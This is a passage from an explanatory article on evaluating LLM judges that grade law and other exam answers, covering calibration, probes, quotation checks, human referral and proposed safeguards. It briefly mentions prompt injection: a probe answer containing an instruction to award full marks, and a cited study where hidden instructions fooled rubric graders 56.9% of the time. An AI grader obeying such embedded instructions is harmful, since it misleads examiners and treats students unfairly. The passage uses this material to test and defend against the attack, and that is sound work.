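Sunkavalli used 30 to 100 human-graded essays to remove most of the error that this kind of correction can fix. In the worst case, the rate of wrongful fails dropped from 56% to 10%. The judges still disagreed with the human scores on particular essays. Averaging several runs of the same judge didn't help, because it made the scores steadier but not more accurate.

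The sample of graded answers has to be split by task. Suppose a law school has 200 graded scripts from ten exams. If it adjusts the judge's prompt on half the scripts from each exam and tests it on the other half, the prompt will suit those ten exams, and a good result is weak evidence of how the judge would do on an eleventh. Nagl would instead adjust the judge on some exams and test it on others, which requires more exams, not just more scripts. The 87 scripts that Al Zubaer and colleagues used cover only two cases, so they can't show how well a judge would grade a third.

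The experts must also grade before they see the judge's verdict, because graders tend to move towards a grade they have already seen. Suppose an examiner would have given a script 8 points, but sees that the judge gave it 5 and settles on 6. The gap between their grades shrinks from 3 points to 1, although the judge hasn't improved. If the experts grade blind, the school can fairly test whether the judge agrees with them as well as they agree with one another, for example by using the alternative annotator test.

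Each new version of a model needs its own check. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and found that grading severity shifted in all five, by up to 133 points. A school that switched models without checking could have mistaken such a shift for a decline in its students' writing. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. The school can reuse its human-graded essays for this, so later checks take much less work than the first.

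In a field with rival schools, each school needs its own sample. An average of Hanafi and Shafi'i grades for an essay on funeral prayers would represent neither school. Calibration can also change the standard unintentionally if a program adjusts the points for each criterion until the totals match past grades, because those points determine how much each criterion counts. Nagl would require the examiner to approve such a change.

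### Probes with known results

A probe is an answer that the examiner writes or edits so that the correct effect on the grade is known in advance. In the exam about the misidentified painting, Ana argued soundly that the seller could undo the sale, and Ben argued soundly that the sale stood. Following Nagl's recommendations, the examiner could test a judge like this:

| Probe | Required result |
|---|---|
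| An empty page, or a copy of the facts | Almost no points |
| Ana's answer, padded with repetition | No higher score |
| Ana's answer, paraphrased | The same score |
| Ana's answer without her reasons for who bore the risk | A lower score |
| Ana's answer with an invented court decision added | No higher score |
| Ana's answer with an instruction to award full marks | No higher score |
| Ben's answer | Full credit for his defensible alternative |

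The examiner has to write these with care. A paraphrase that changes "void" to "voidable" changes the law, so the score should change too.

*GPBam* tested its judges with the simplest kind of probe. They gave 100 points to the reference solutions and 0 to copied facts and to solutions to the wrong case. This test is a useful minimum, but a judge that only measured similarity to the reference could pass it and still fail Ben.

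Ben's answer is the most important probe for an interpretive field, but it also takes the most work, because an expert has to write a sound alternative and other experts have to confirm that it deserves full credit. The other probes take little work, and some test for a serious weakness. Nagl cites a study in which instructions hidden in an answer succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on rubric-based graders. A judge that resists one known attack may still be vulnerable to another that a student finds.

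### Quotations that code can check

A judge may award points for something the student never wrote. To prevent this, the examiner can require the judge to quote a passage for every point it awards. A short program that costs almost nothing to run can then check that the passage appears in the student's answer.

When a program checks a judge's quotation against the student's answer, it proves only that the words are there. Suppose a student writes, "One might say that the seller took the risk by relying on a single opinion. But the buyer relied on it too." A judge could quote the first sentence as proof that the student placed the risk on the seller. The program would accept the quotation, although the student went on to reject that argument. Even when the judge understands the passage correctly, somebody still has to decide whether the argument is good enough to earn the points.

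The judge can't quote an omission, so it has to give a reason for each missing point. Nagl also insists that a student never lose points because a quotation fails the check. A failed check is the grading system's fault, and the system should run the judge again or pass the script to the examiner.

### Referring uncertain answers to people

A model judge can leave an answer to human graders when its reported confidence is low, when its verdict changes between runs, or when a panel of judges disagrees. The examiner uses a sample of expert-graded answers to find the confidence level at which the judge agrees with experts often enough. People grade everything below that level. The resulting accuracy is an average for answers similar to the sample, so it doesn't guarantee that any individual student's answer is graded correctly.

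Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, tried a different signal of uncertainty. GPT-5 graded 342 students' handwritten work. From all its grades, the researchers estimated how able each student was and how hard each rubric item was, and then referred an item to a person if GPT-5's score was surprising for that student. R², the square of the correlation with the teaching assistants' marks, rose as they referred more items:

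| Items sent to people | R² |
|---|---|
| None | .85 |
| About 19% | .89 |
| About 70% | .95 |

Kortemeyer and colleagues describe the strictest setting as human-level accuracy, but they don't report how closely two assistants agree. At that setting, people would have had to grade about 70% of the items even in calculus, where most steps are right or wrong.

One case also shows how such a filter can miss errors. A strong student made a sign error and then calculated correctly from the wrong result. The assistant gave credit for the later steps, but GPT-5 didn't, and it generally failed to give this kind of credit. The filter flagged the low score because it was surprising for a strong student, but it might have accepted the same score for a weak one. The strictest setting avoids this by also referring every item that GPT-5 gave almost no credit, which helps explain why people had so much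 left to grade.

Confident errors are the hardest to catch, and asking a second model doesn't help much. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), using 5,003 human-graded verdicts, including some from HealthBench. Their first judge, Jev, is a cheap model that returns only probabilities. When three general models graded the answers on which Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of their verdicts repeated its error. If their errors had been unrelated, about 50% would have.

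Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. Jev and the general models usually graded more strictly than the human raters did, so some of their shared errors may reflect the raters' unwritten habits. That is still a reason to refer answers to a person who knows those habits rather than to another model.

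Examiners can also refer answers for reasons other than low confidence. Nagl would flag answers that take an unexpected approach, contradict themselves or fall close to the pass mark. People could regrade a random sample of the confident verdicts to see how often they are wrong.

### Specialist models and expert personas

The few direct tests give little support for using a legal model to grade law or a medical model to grade medicine. Al Zubaer and colleagues tried three models with extra training for law or for German. The legal model Saul-54B couldn't process enough text for the criminal-law case, and its best kappa in public law was .16, far below GPT-5's. The other two often failed to return a grade in the required format. All three are much older than GPT-5, so these results show only that legal training didn't make up for a weaker model, not that it is harmful. OpenBioLLM's biomedical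 training likewise gave it no advantage in spotting incomplete medical answers.

Medicine offers little more evidence, because only 6 of the 49 studies reviewed by Li, Akhtar and colleagues used a judge adapted to the field, even counting those that only told the model to play an expert. Adding such a persona takes one line in the prompt, but it brought GPT-4's judgments only slightly closer to those of dietitians and psychologists. In theology, Chao had not yet compared the simulated Christian reviewers with real ones.

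Training a judge on expert grades looks more promising than training it on specialist texts, as Buckley and colleagues showed with the small medical judge they trained. But such a judge learns one panel's grading habits, so the choice of panel matters even more.

### Nagl's trustworthy rubric judge

In October 2026, Nagl proposed a "trustworthy rubric judge" for law exams, which combines seven safeguards:

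1. The examiner writes or approves a rubric that rewards arguments and allows for alternative routes. If a criterion changes during grading, the change applies to every script.
2. The judge quotes a passage for each credit, and code checks the quotation.
3. The judge has to pass probes before it grades real scripts.
4. The judge grades a sample several times, with each version of the rubric and alongside a second judge. This shows how much the grades depend on the run, the rubric and the model.
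5. Experts grade a sample blind, and the examiner compares the judge with them again whenever the model changes.
6. The judge proposes a grade and flags difficult scripts, but the examiner reads every script and decides.
7. The system records the rubric, the model version, the prompts, the judge's proposal and every change the examiner makes.

Each safeguard has some support from law or from research in other fields, but nobody has tested the whole combination. Nagl and two colleagues are preparing a first study on one German exam.

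The sixth safeguard limits how much work the judge can save. German law requires examiners to read each script themselves, so a school that follows the proposal can't use the judge to skip the easy scripts. The school would have to justify the judge's cost through fairer or more consistent grades.

That depends on whether examiners correct the judge when it is confidently wrong, which is also untested. Researchers could plant wrong proposed grades among correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones the examiners change. Half of the examiners could grade each script before seeing the proposed grade, as Nagl recommends, and the other half could see it first. If the second group missed more of the planted errors, exam boards would have good reason to hide the judge's grade until the examiner has chosen one.
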